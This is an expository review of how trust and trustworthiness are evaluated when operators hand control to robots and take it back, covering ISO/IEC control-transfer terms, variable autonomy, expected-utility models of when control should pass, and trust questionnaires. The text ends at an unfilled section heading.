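# Evaluating trustworthiness when people hand control to robots and other embodied autonomous agents

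## What it means to hand control to a robot, and what trustworthy means here

An embodied autonomous agent, or robot, is a machine with a physical body that senses its surroundings, plans, and acts toward a goal without continuous human direction. Self-driving cars and tracked inspection machines are both robots in this sense. Many robots run by themselves only part of the time. A person drives, lets the robot's software drive for a while, and then takes over again. Each change in who or what controls the robot is a transfer of control. Most of the methods for studying these transfers come from human-computer interaction (HCI) and human-robot interaction (HRI). These fields have no agreed test of whether a robot deserves the control a person gives it, or of whether the transfer is safe and the person understands it.

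### An inspection robot with two modes

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, worked with a remotely operated robot, partly in simulation, on tasks modelled on disaster response. The operator sits at a laptop away from the robot and sees video from its front camera beside a map showing its estimated position. In teleoperation, the operator drives with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks a point on the map, and navigation software plans a path and drives the robot there. A joypad button switches between the two modes.

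Pressing that button to start autonomy is a handover to the robot. A return of control is the reverse, whether the robot requests it or the person seizes it. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, gives some good reasons for each. In a safe area, autonomous navigation frees the operator to do something else, such as build up situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), while the operator needs the joypad for fine movements and unforeseen failures. An operator over-delegates by handing over in situations the robot cannot manage, and under-delegates by keeping hold of the joypad when the robot would have coped.

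The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have given the parts of a transfer exact names, in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 8200. Their definitions run as follows:

- A **controller** is an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control, which means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch.
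- A **control point** is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply controls. It can be a switch, a software function or a subsystem that receives signals.
- **Disengagement** is the process in which a controller releases a set of control points.
- **Engagement** is the process in which a controller takes over a set of control points. It can include a confirmation that the transfer has happened.
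- **Transfer of control** is the process in which the controller of a system changes. Disengagement and engagement are its two complementary parts.

The joypad and the clickable map are control points on the inspection robot. ISO/IEC note that control points are transferred even if the new controller then does nothing with them, so a transfer does not require anyone to steer.

Releasing control and taking it up are separate events, so one can happen without the other. Suppose the operator clicks a goal and puts the joypad down, but the software has lost the robot's position on the map and rejects the goal. Neither the operator nor the software is then controlling the robot. In other cases, both may control the wheels at once and send conflicting commands. ISO/IEC also define an out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance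 because communication has failed, and note that a system can be in an unsafe state and still operate as specified. A robot that rolls correctly toward its goal after the radio link has dropped is therefore unsafe.

The definitions need one adjustment before they fit a handover to a robot. ISO/IEC hold that an AI system does not control itself; an external agent controls it. Taken literally, this means the operator has nobody to hand control to. Chiou and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the hardware as a resource over which two agents, the operator and the control software, have control rights. The ISO/IEC specification seems designed mainly for the return of control to the operator. Its two conditions for controllability are that the system can show its state to a controller and that it can accept and execute the controller's instructions. A robot could meet both and still be very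 bad at navigating rubble.

### The four phases of a transfer

It helps to split the whole episode into the decision to hand over, the release, the period of robot control, and the return.

From records of earlier trials, Chiou and colleagues identified three factors behind operators' switches between manual and autonomous driving: the mode a person instinctively returns to, the context, and a drop in performance. Context can prompt a switch in advance, as when an operator sees noise increasing in the sensor data and takes the joypad before the autonomous driving gets worse. The instinctive preference makes it hard to measure trust by counting handovers, because both trust in the software and a liking for being in control influence that preference.

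The operator need not be the only one who decides. In a human-initiative system only the person can switch modes. In a mixed-initiative system the software can switch them too, and for that it needs some measure of how things are going. Chiou and colleagues used speed. A planner with an idealised view of the map, free of sensor noise and unexpected obstacles, computes the speed $s_E$ at which the robot ought to be moving toward its goal. The software subtracts the actual speed $s_R$ and smooths the result over time:

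$$e_t = s_E - s_R, \qquad E_t = \alpha e_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.06$, a brief stop barely changes $E_t$, but a long one raises it. The first version changed the mode whenever $E_t$ exceeded 0.07 metres per second, and it switched so often in a pilot that the researchers abandoned it. The replacement doesn't change the mode while the robot is reversing, because forward speed alone can't distinguish a robot backing out of a dead end from one that is failing.

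When control is released, the main risk is that the person does not notice or misunderstands who now has it. When the software changed modes in these experiments, the operator heard an aircraft engine-failure alarm, then a synthetic voice naming the new mode, and saw a notice on the screen. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), a position paper, also argues for making mode changes and requests for intervention easy to notice, but cautions that these cues need calibrating too, because the way a robot presents its confidence changes how people use it.

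While the robot is in control, the operator may be briefing a rescue team, reading instruments or just watching. Evaluators can record plenty about the robot during this time but much less about the operator, who may be losing situation awareness without showing it.

Returning control then tests what the person still knows. The most common measure of the return is take-over time, the time between a request that the person resume control and their first effective control action. Operator and software may also compete for control, as Chiou and colleagues found in their experiment with a physical robot. They consider this one of the two main unsolved problems of mixed-initiative design. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when autonomy should change. In its examples, an unreliable drone near civilians should drop to a lower level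 of autonomy, either because a human steps in or because the software hands control back, while a slow rover mapping an empty building may keep full autonomy. This rule is based on moral stakes, which a speed gap does not measure, as well as performance.

### Shared control, traded control and levels of autonomy

Using a joypad button to make control all-or-nothing is a design choice. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, distinguished shared control, in which the human and the computer are active at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. The field still uses this distinction.

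Chiou and colleagues relate traded and shared control using a formalism from the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa. Let $U$ be the person's command and $P$ the robot's prediction of what the person intends. An arbitration function with values between 0 and 1 determines how much of the robot's correction goes into the final command. At one extreme $U$ passes through unchanged, which is teleoperation, and at the other the robot's command replaces it, which is autonomy. Traded control switches between these extremes, while shared control operates between them, as when a wheelchair adjusts its user's steering to avoid a door frame. This difference affects measurement because a trade happens at a moment that a tester can time, whereas a blend may shift authority gradually, with no clear moment at which a take-over begins.

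Variable autonomy is the broader idea. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers and defined it as a way for people and robots to work together in which the robot does more or less by itself as the context changes during a task. Researchers have studied much the same thing under the names adjustable, sliding, adaptive and dynamic autonomy, and they disagree about what it includes. An editorial by Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues (2024), *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming*, counts shared control as part of the field. Reinmund and colleagues object that a robot with shared control does not necessarily vary its autonomy, since the blending of human and robot control may be a single fixed mode. Their distinction is more useful for studying transfers of control because it focuses on changes in the robot's autonomy.

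A level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, planning and acting the robot does itself at a given moment. The first scale, in the same 1978 report, had ten levels, and Reinmund and colleagues trace the later ones. Parasuraman and co-workers split automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), so a machine can rank high on one and low on another. Beer and co-workers described ten levels for robots, based on whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. The best-known scale is SAE J3016 for road vehicles, which runs from Level 0, where the human does the driving, to Level 5, where the automation drives under any condition.

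Critics mainly object that a single scale treats control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the robot gains the person must lose. Bradshaw and co-workers pointed out that a more autonomous system does not necessarily need less human control, and that it tends to create new and demanding mental work for its operators. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is a more serious problem. The more automation designers add, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over successfully when they have to. Shneiderman replaced the single scale with two axes, one for human control and one for automation, so that both can be high.

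Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that 238 of 500 HRI papers that mentioned autonomy in the title, abstract or keywords used the word only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 papers it was at least partly the absence of a human operator. Kim and colleagues separate how much the human is involved from how much the robot is. A teleoperated robot and a drone swarm both keep their operators busy, but the swarm contributes much goal-directed behaviour of its own and the teleoperated robot almost none. They suggest that this kind of confusion explains why one study reports that more autonomy raises trust and another that it lowers trust, since the first apparently varied human intervention and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. This is only a plausible reading of two studies. Still, a tester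 who knows only that a robot is "Level 3" on a scale knows little about what the person has to do.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward relying on the robot, and it can be mistaken. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the robot and its deployment that justify relying on it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on showing lay users the limits of an AI model, makes the same distinction, treating trust as a psychological state and trustworthiness as system properties such as competence and reliability. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness under the conditions that users actually meet. Trustworthiness depends on the deployment because the same navigation software may justify reliance in a mapped warehouse but not in a smoke-filled one.

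A Georgia Tech experiment shows how much trust and trustworthiness can differ. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, presented in 2016, describes how each participant first dealt with a robot in an ordinary task and then faced an emergency simulated with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it perform poorly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Following the robot is not a pure measure of trust, because some participants may have assumed that the experimenters had supplied a working one. Still, its recent record gave half of them poor grounds for relying on it.

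The opposite error, delegating too little, is harder to document. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, crews drove their robots entirely by teleoperation although the machines had various autonomous capabilities, and Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust. Newly trained plant workers steered for hours in hazmat suits, work that autonomy ought to relieve. It is reasonable to suspect that the crews delegated too little, but confirming it would require evidence of how the autonomy would have performed in a wrecked reactor building.

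A single trust score can also hide where an operator's trust doesn't match the robot's abilities. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on remotely driven ground robots, observes that an operator might trust the robot's terrain mapping but distrust its path planning, and treats trust as a changing willingness to rely on particular functions. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) aims for trust that matches the robot's skills, so higher trust is not an improvement if the robot lacks those skills.

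### What the guidelines ask of a trustworthy system

The most widely cited list of what makes AI trustworthy comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Union appointed. It has seven requirements: human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and sound data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, regard for society and the environment, and accountability. A self-assessment checklist followed in July 2020, and the EU AI Act refers to the seven as non-binding principles. The group wrote them for AI in general, and four are especially hard to meet when a person hands control to a machine.

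Handing control to a robot changes how a person oversees it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a human in the loop, who can intervene in individual decisions, from a human on the loop, who mainly monitors, and a human out of the loop, who does not intervene. An operator who presses the autonomy button moves from driving to monitoring in a second, and one who turns to other work may end up out of the loop without choosing to. An assessment that assumes only one of these roles therefore covers only part of the robot's operation.

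The expert group's account of robustness and safety includes a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. For many robots, the fallback is for the person to take back control, so the plan is only as good as that person's readiness to do so. Transparency requires that people know the system's capabilities and limitations. Before handing over control, the operator needs to know what the robot can and cannot do in that particular corridor and under those sensor conditions, which a general description in a manual will not cover.

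Responsibility is harder to assign when control passes between a person and a robot than when one of them has it throughout. If a robot hits something two seconds after returning control to its operator, the fault may lie with the software for returning control too late, the operator for reacting slowly, or the designer for allowing too little time. Philosophers and engineers discuss this problem in terms of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a responsible person.

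The other three requirements also matter for robots, but transferring control does not inherently put them at risk. Fairness could easily join the list, though, if a take-over deadline suits only young, quick drivers. Kowald and colleagues caution that technical requirements such as robustness can draw on established metrics and test procedures, while human-centred ones often need more nuanced assessment. Control transfer involves both kinds of requirement.

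### What a standard evaluation would be

A standard evaluation fixes the tasks, measures, procedure and form of reporting so that results from different laboratories can be compared. In their early work, Chiou and colleagues found that personality, experience with robots or video games, and different ways of exploring a map could produce large variation in the results, making control systems hard to compare. They therefore required participants to finish a training course within a time limit and without collisions before starting a trial. The simulator added sensor noise while the robot was in a marked region. All participants had the same map and the same instruction about which task came first, and each collision added ten seconds to the score.

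This makes one laboratory's experiments repeatable, but not comparable with a study of wheelchairs or cars, which uses different tasks and scores. Reinmund and colleagues found that even the terms differ between studies.

Transparency and explainability are what a common test would most need to cover, and they are also what the field has studied least. In *Who's in charge here?*, Methnani and colleagues (2024) surveyed variable-autonomy robotics and found that research mostly overlooks them or does not consider them explicitly, even though poor or untimely changes of autonomy can lead to errors, control conflicts, frustration and disuse. Testers can therefore score how well a robot drives after a handover, but they have no agreed way to establish whether the person who handed over control understood what the robot would do next.

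## Theory: when control should pass, and what that tells a tester to measure

An operator who drives better than the robot should not always have control, because the operator may take too long to respond. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) shows how to weigh skill against delay. Its agents were software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. An inspection robot that stops at a blocked corridor while its operator is busy has much the same problem.

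### The value of a transfer

Each assistant often had to decide whether its user would make it to a meeting. The user was the better judge but might not reply. The first version of the system learned from examples when to ask, then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

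Scerri and colleagues concluded that the software had to plan a whole sequence of transfers in advance. Their transfer-of-control strategies specify who holds a decision and for how long. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, and if the human doesn't answer, the agent decides. A strategy can also include actions that delay the decision but have a drawback, such as postponing a meeting once by 15 minutes. For a robot, the nearest equivalent is slowing down or stopping.

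The worth of a strategy is its expected utility:

$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\big[EQ(t) - W(t)\big]\,dt$$

- $t$ is the time since the decision came up.
- $P(t)$ is the probability density of getting a decision at time $t$ from whoever holds control at that moment.
- $EQ(t)$ is the expected quality of that decision: the benefit or harm of each possible choice, multiplied by its probability and summed.
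- $W(t)$ is the cost that has built up by time $t$ because nobody has decided.

The integral runs over every moment at which the decision might come and weights each by its likelihood. An agent A that decides at once simply gets $EQ_A(0) - W(0)$. If the human H has until time $T$ and the agent then takes over, the integral splits in two:

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^T P_H(t)\,\big[EQ_H(t) - W(t)\big]\,dt \;+\; \big[EQ_A(T) - W(T)\big]\int_T^\infty P_H(t)\,dt$$

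The first term covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

Taking an action that gives the person more time to respond does some harm itself, but it reduces the harm from waiting afterwards. In the worked version of the model, this helped most when the chance of a response was moderate. If the person is very unlikely to answer, as when a robot stops for an operator who has gone home, the extra time is wasted. If an answer is about to arrive, little waiting remains, so the extra time helps little.

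### A worked example

Suppose the robot at the blocked corridor has to choose a way round. Its own choice is worth 0.6, and it can make that choice at once. The operator's choice is worth 0.9 but comes after an exponentially distributed delay, which means that the chance of an answer in the next second stays the same however long the robot has already waited. Each second of waiting costs 0.02. If the mean delay is $m$ seconds, the average waiting cost is $0.02m$, and leaving the decision with the operator is worth

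$$EU_H = 0.9 - 0.02m$$

| Mean delay | Robot decides at once | Robot waits for the operator | Robot waits up to 10 seconds, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 15 seconds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 seconds | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The robot should wait for the operator if the mean delay is 10 seconds but act on its own if it is 20, even though the operator's judgement is just as good in both cases. The break-even delay is 15 seconds, the gap in quality between the two choices (0.3) divided by the loss in value per second of waiting (0.02). If the robot's choice were worth 0.5, the break-even delay would be 20 seconds.

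The last column comes from $EU_{HA}$, which for these numbers is $0.6 + (1 - e^{-T/m})(0.3 - 0.02m)$. For any time limit $T$, this value lies between the values for deciding at once and waiting indefinitely, so a limit never beats the better of the two. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that if the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a response stays constant, an agent that was right to give up control gains nothing by taking it back.

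Time limits are useful when those conditions fail. The researchers modelled a small meeting in which the penalty for waiting grew exponentially and the user was in the office. Leaving the decision with the user indefinitely scored −277, having the agent decide at once scored 14.8, and having the agent ask first and later take the decision back scored 41.9.

The distribution of the operator's delays matters too, not just the average. Suppose the operator at the blocked corridor is watching the screen half the time and answers in 2 seconds, and is away the other half and answers in 28. The average delay is still 15 seconds, and waiting indefinitely is still worth 0.6. But a robot that waits 3 seconds and then decides for itself gets 0.86 when the operator is watching and 0.54 when the operator is away, for an average of 0.70. A test therefore has to measure the distribution of the person's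 delays as well as the robot's competence. Driving researchers already measure a similar delay, called take-over time.

The delay also depends as much on the situation as on the person. In the office system, users took about five minutes to answer a message on their workstation, about an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when the question was whether they would give a talk. An operator's response time at a laboratory desk may therefore be a poor predictor of their response time in the field.

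A tester can't judge a robot's competence from how often it asks for help, because a robot that seldom asks may be skilled or may be working where mistakes do little harm. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting with the office assistants, the number of situations in which the software would consult its user peaked at middling penalties. At low penalties the software could act without asking because its mistakes did little harm, and at high penalties it could confidently leave the meeting as scheduled.

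Most of the evidence for the model comes from that one office, where ten people used the system over seven months and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the researchers replaced the learned rules with a planner based on expected utility, the assistants never repeated the early disasters. That is encouraging, though the inventors were among the users. The only comparison for robots uses earlier work by Goodrich and co-workers, who tested four control systems for remotely operated robots, from pure teleoperation to full autonomy. They found that the more autonomous systems lost less performance when the operator neglected them. The model yields curves of the same general shape, but this is weak support because Scerri and colleagues already knew those results when they chose the model's decision qualities and waiting costs.

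### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The blocked-corridor robot can detect that it needs a decision, but often a machine cannot determine whether the person wants its help at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this case, which Horvitz built for LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to put appointments in the user's calendar.

Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has the goal $G$ that the machine could help with. The expected utility of taking the action $A$ is

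$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

where $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting when the user wants it and $u(A,\neg G)$ the value of acting when the user does not. Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same form with their own pairs of values. Each formula is a straight line in $p$, and the machine picks whichever line is highest. Acting pays best when the user wants help and worst when the user doesn't. Asking costs a little in either case, so it usually wins in the middle. The crossing points give two thresholds: below the lower one the machine does nothing, between them it asks, and above the upper one it acts.

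Suppose a wheelchair's software can steer its user through a doorway, do nothing, or ask first. Steering is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants help and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The chair should do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.8, and steer when it is above 0.8. If the user is deep in conversation and asking is worth only 0.6, the chair should ask only between 0.5 and 0.6. If asking is worth less than about 0.56, the chair should never ask.

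Horvitz let users set the thresholds themselves, so they didn't have to assign numerical values to outcomes. A tester can check whether such a system's probabilities are calibrated, so that when the software estimates a probability of 0.8 that users want help, they do want it about 80% of the time. A tester can also check whether the thresholds suit the harm a wrong action would do. The threshold should be much higher for a lurch toward a door frame, which can injure someone, than for opening a calendar window, which is a nuisance if unneeded.

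The rule has no term for how long an answer takes, although LookOut did withdraw its question if the user ignored it. Scerri and colleagues point out that once the losses from waiting become significant, the choice between acting and asking can change even though $p$ has not. These losses are usually significant for a moving robot.

### Trust against self-confidence

Designers can use both of these models to program the choice. Where only the person can switch modes, the person chooses without calculating integrals. Lee and Moray proposed a simpler account, in which operators hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in their own manual control, and otherwise keep it.

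Early evidence comes from four experiments reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), in which operators could run a simulated pasteurization plant by hand or through three automatic controllers. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers. These figures are for the whole model, so they do not show how much the comparison of trust with self-confidence explains alone. A further experiment with different faults gave the same pattern, and the standing biases matched the operators' general attitudes toward automation.

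A fault affected trust over several trials, so a single rating straight after a failure may miss part of the effect. Operators also checked automation more often when they distrusted it, so a tester can use the frequency of checking as a sign of distrust without asking them.

But trust does not always lead to a handover. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe trust as shaping the intention to rely on automation, which may or may not lead to actual reliance. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A tester who sees someone keep hold of the joypad needs to rule out these explanations before recording distrust.

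Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a robot's success rate falls from 90% to 50% and the operator's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Testers cannot detect poor resolution in an experiment where the robot's ability is fixed.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested the account with 240 people and 7,200 decisions. Each participant did ten trials on each of three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. In every trial the participant either answered or let an AI answer, then saw the correct answer and rated the AI's chance of being right next time. The AI was a script with no body, with its accuracy fixed at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

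People were more likely to delegate when they believed more in the AI and less likely when they were more confident in themselves, as Lee and Moray's account predicts. In a statistical model that included both, ten more points of belief (on a 100-point scale) raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Self-confidence was a less consistent predictor and had no clear effect before the first trial of a task.

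The participants were slow to learn how good the AI was. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes,

$$\Delta b = \frac{f - b}{n_0 + k}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the AI has just been right and 0 if wrong, $b$ is the Bayesian estimate of its accuracy before that outcome, $k$ is the number of outcomes seen so far, including this one, and $n_0$ measures how firmly the person held the initial belief. For someone who starts at 60% with $n_0 = 9$, one error should take the estimate down by 6 points. The participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

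They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When their final rating on one task was ten points higher, their starting rating on the next was about three points higher, although the AI's accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on pictures. If people treat robots the same way, an operator who has watched a robot cross a clean corridor without trouble will expect too much of it on rubble. A tester would want to record what people expect before the first handover in each new setting, and vary the order of the settings.

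It is uncertain whether people treat robots the same way. Participants had unlimited time, their choices put nobody in danger, and they learned the correct answer every time. A person who hands control to a robot on a staircase may get no clear feedback until the robot falls.

A person with accurate beliefs can still make the wrong choice, because comparing trust with self-confidence leaves out delay. In terms of the utility formula, trust is the person's estimate of the robot's decision quality, and self-confidence is their estimate of their own. An operator who correctly estimates these at 0.6 and 0.9 will want to keep the corridor decision, but if that operator takes 20 seconds on average to respond, the result is worth 0.5, less than the robot's 0.6.

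### Control that a person can use

Expected utility also leaves out who is responsible for the result, which people seem to care about when they delegate. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and co-workers, again with a pasteurization plant, in which operators could hand a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over when the partner was a machine, possibly because operators saw the final responsibility as their own with a machine but as shared with a person.

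The concept of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where having a human present to authorise each use of force does not guarantee such control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two requirements for it: tracking, which means the system responds to relevant human reasons, and tracing, which means its actions lead back to a responsible person. That person must be aware of the responsibility and accept it, not just be named as responsible.

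In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue that variable autonomy can secure this kind of control. Designers of a system with variable autonomy must first decide which functions can be transferred, who may transfer them, and under what conditions. These decisions assign roles and responsibilities, which supports tracing. The person taking over also has to know when and why to act, so the designer must give them timely information about the system and its surroundings. On this view, a system that competently transfers control in both directions already has much of what accountability and transparency require.

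The paper's worked case is the credit card Apple launched in 2019. Some women received much lower limits than their husbands, and Apple's representatives could not explain the decisions because another company had supplied the algorithm. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor handling of appeals. The paper argues that under variable autonomy, a known person could have taken over a disputed application, examined it and answered for the outcome. This is persuasive for credit, where a disputed decision can wait for a reviewer and the bank can reverse it. It is less persuasive for collisions, which nobody can review before they happen.

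The harder case is a person who formally holds control but cannot use it. For example, an operator might be listed on the duty sheet, have trained on the robot, have accepted responsibility for it and have a working joypad. While the robot drives itself, the operator turns to another task. An alarm sounds two seconds before the robot reaches a hole in the floor, but the operator needs eight seconds to make sense of the video. The system has the defined roles, switch, alarm and log that variable autonomy requires on paper. Tracing appears to succeed because it leads to someone who accepted responsibility, but the operator's reasons for stopping the robot cannot affect it in time.

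Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew were in command throughout and had ample time to intervene, but did not. People with formal control can fail to use it because they are unaware of a problem, as well as because they have too little time.

Methnani and colleagues anticipate part of the problem. They accept that human presence is not enough, and that a person may have too little information to influence a system rationally. They warn that assuming someone will take over immediately can be disastrous in high-risk situations, and they require that whoever receives control be capable, available and authorised. This requirement strengthens the argument but also makes it partly empirical. A design document can show that the operator is authorised, but only measurement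 can show that they are available and capable at the moment of transfer. Variable autonomy therefore does not secure meaningful human control by itself.

It seems that tracking need not depend on the operator. A robot that detects holes and stops for them responds to human reasons that its designers built in, so it may be under meaningful human control even while the operator looks elsewhere. But if only the robot's own braking could have prevented the fall, tracing should assign responsibility mainly to the people who designed and approved that arrangement, rather than to the operator named on the duty sheet. A test of meaningful human control, for which Verhagen and co-workers have developed a method, should therefore establish what each named person could have changed.

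### Where the assumptions fail for physical robots

The utility formula needs the decision quality of both parties as an input. In the office system, the researchers assumed that users who answered were right, which is reasonable when the question is whether they will attend their own meeting. A robot's competence varies with dust, light and terrain, and may be unknown in its current location. The operator's competence is no more certain, because it depends on what happened earlier in the episode. The formula lets decision quality change with time but not with who has been in control. If ten minutes of watching the robot drive lowers the operator's decision quality from 0.9 to 0.7, the tie in the corridor example moves from 15 seconds to 5. An experiment that measures operators only when they are fresh will overestimate how much returning control to them improves safety.

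Preferences are less stable than the models require. Horvitz let the values assigned to outcomes shift with context, for example when a user is rushed, but the machine has to detect the shift or be told about it. In the office, some people started arriving a minute or two early in case their software assistant treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Others barred it from acting alone in situations where they knew they would want to decide. Scerri and colleagues added a way for users to impose such rules, because the plan the software calculated as best was not always what people wanted. A passenger in a self-driving car may accept a lorry passing close by one day and be frightened by it another, and a test that always scores outcomes the same way will miss this.

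Switching control also has a downside that the basic formula omits. In the corridor example, with a mean delay of 10 seconds, a penalty of 0.1 for interrupting the operator cancels the whole advantage of asking. The office planner did include a penalty for contacting the user, which was higher for a mobile phone than for a message on the workstation. Physical transfers carry other risks. A car at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres during a two-second gap in which neither party is steering properly. A slow machine in an empty building can stop to allow more time with little harm, but stopping on a motorway creates a new danger.

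The model also calculates the value of a single isolated decision, which ends when someone makes it, whereas steering is a series of small decisions, each of which affects the next. An operator may also be responsible for several robots at once, and Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that sending a person many requests makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. Delays measured with one robot and one attentive operator will therefore underestimate the delays in a control room where one person oversees six robots.

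## Questionnaires and interviews: what people say about giving up control

Testers can measure an operator's response time, but they can't observe trust or self-confidence directly, so they usually ask operators about them. Questionnaires remain the most common method in human-robot interaction research because they are cheap, easy to repeat and well documented, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an experiment that measured trust at five points.

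### Three trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the most widely used questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They wanted its items to come from data instead of a researcher's theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words had to do with trust, and supplied more words by describing trust themselves. Next, 120 people rated how closely the remaining words related to trust or distrust, and the researchers kept 30. Another 30 people then rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. A cluster analysis, which groups words that people consider similar, produced 12 groups for trust in machines, and each group became one statement in the questionnaire. For example, "cruel" and "harm" became a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome,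 and a group that included "love" and "friendship" became "The system is reliable".

People rate each of the 12 statements on Jian and colleagues' scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and suggested validating it by letting an automated system get worse and checking whether people's reliance and their ratings fall together.

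Schaefer wrote the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016) specifically for robots. The HRI Scale Database entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists its 40 items. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, "function successfully", "malfunction" or "follow directions", and the answers combine into a trust score between 0 and 100%. There is also a 14-item version for repeated use.

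The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) measures several kinds of trust separately. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how 92 people sorted 41 words into groups of their own choosing and then named the groups. The most common names fell under five headings: competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Each heading became a subscale of four items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20 items, which include "predictable", "skilled", "candid" and "considerate". People rate from 0 to 7 how well each item describes the robot, or mark it "Does Not Fit". The competent and reliable subscales measure performance trust, and the other three measure moral trust. Malle and Ullman think the performance items may be enough for a self-driving car.

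### What the items leave out

None of the 72 items in these three questionnaires is about handing over control or taking it back, but some are closely related. Schaefer's "warn people of potential risks in the environment" bears on whether the operator can expect an alert before having to take over. Körber's 19-item scale, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has the item "The system state was always clear to me", and that state includes whether the person or the system is driving.

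The questionnaire items that come closest to measuring willingness to give up control started out as questions for employees about their managers. Mayer and Davis wrote them, and Lyons and Guznov adapted them to machines and added more. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues gave participants a robot version in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021). In one item, participants rate how much they wish they had a good way to monitor the robot's decisions. Another is about whether they would let the robot influence issues that matter to them. These items measure willingness to give up control only in general terms, and someone could answer them all without knowing how to get control back.

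Testers could write the missing questions themselves. Malle and Ullman suggest that a single question, "Do you trust X to do Y?", may be enough if Y is specific. For the inspection robot, Y could be crossing a corridor alone or alerting the operator early enough to take over. An operator might well trust the robot to do the first but not the second.

### How well the scales hold up

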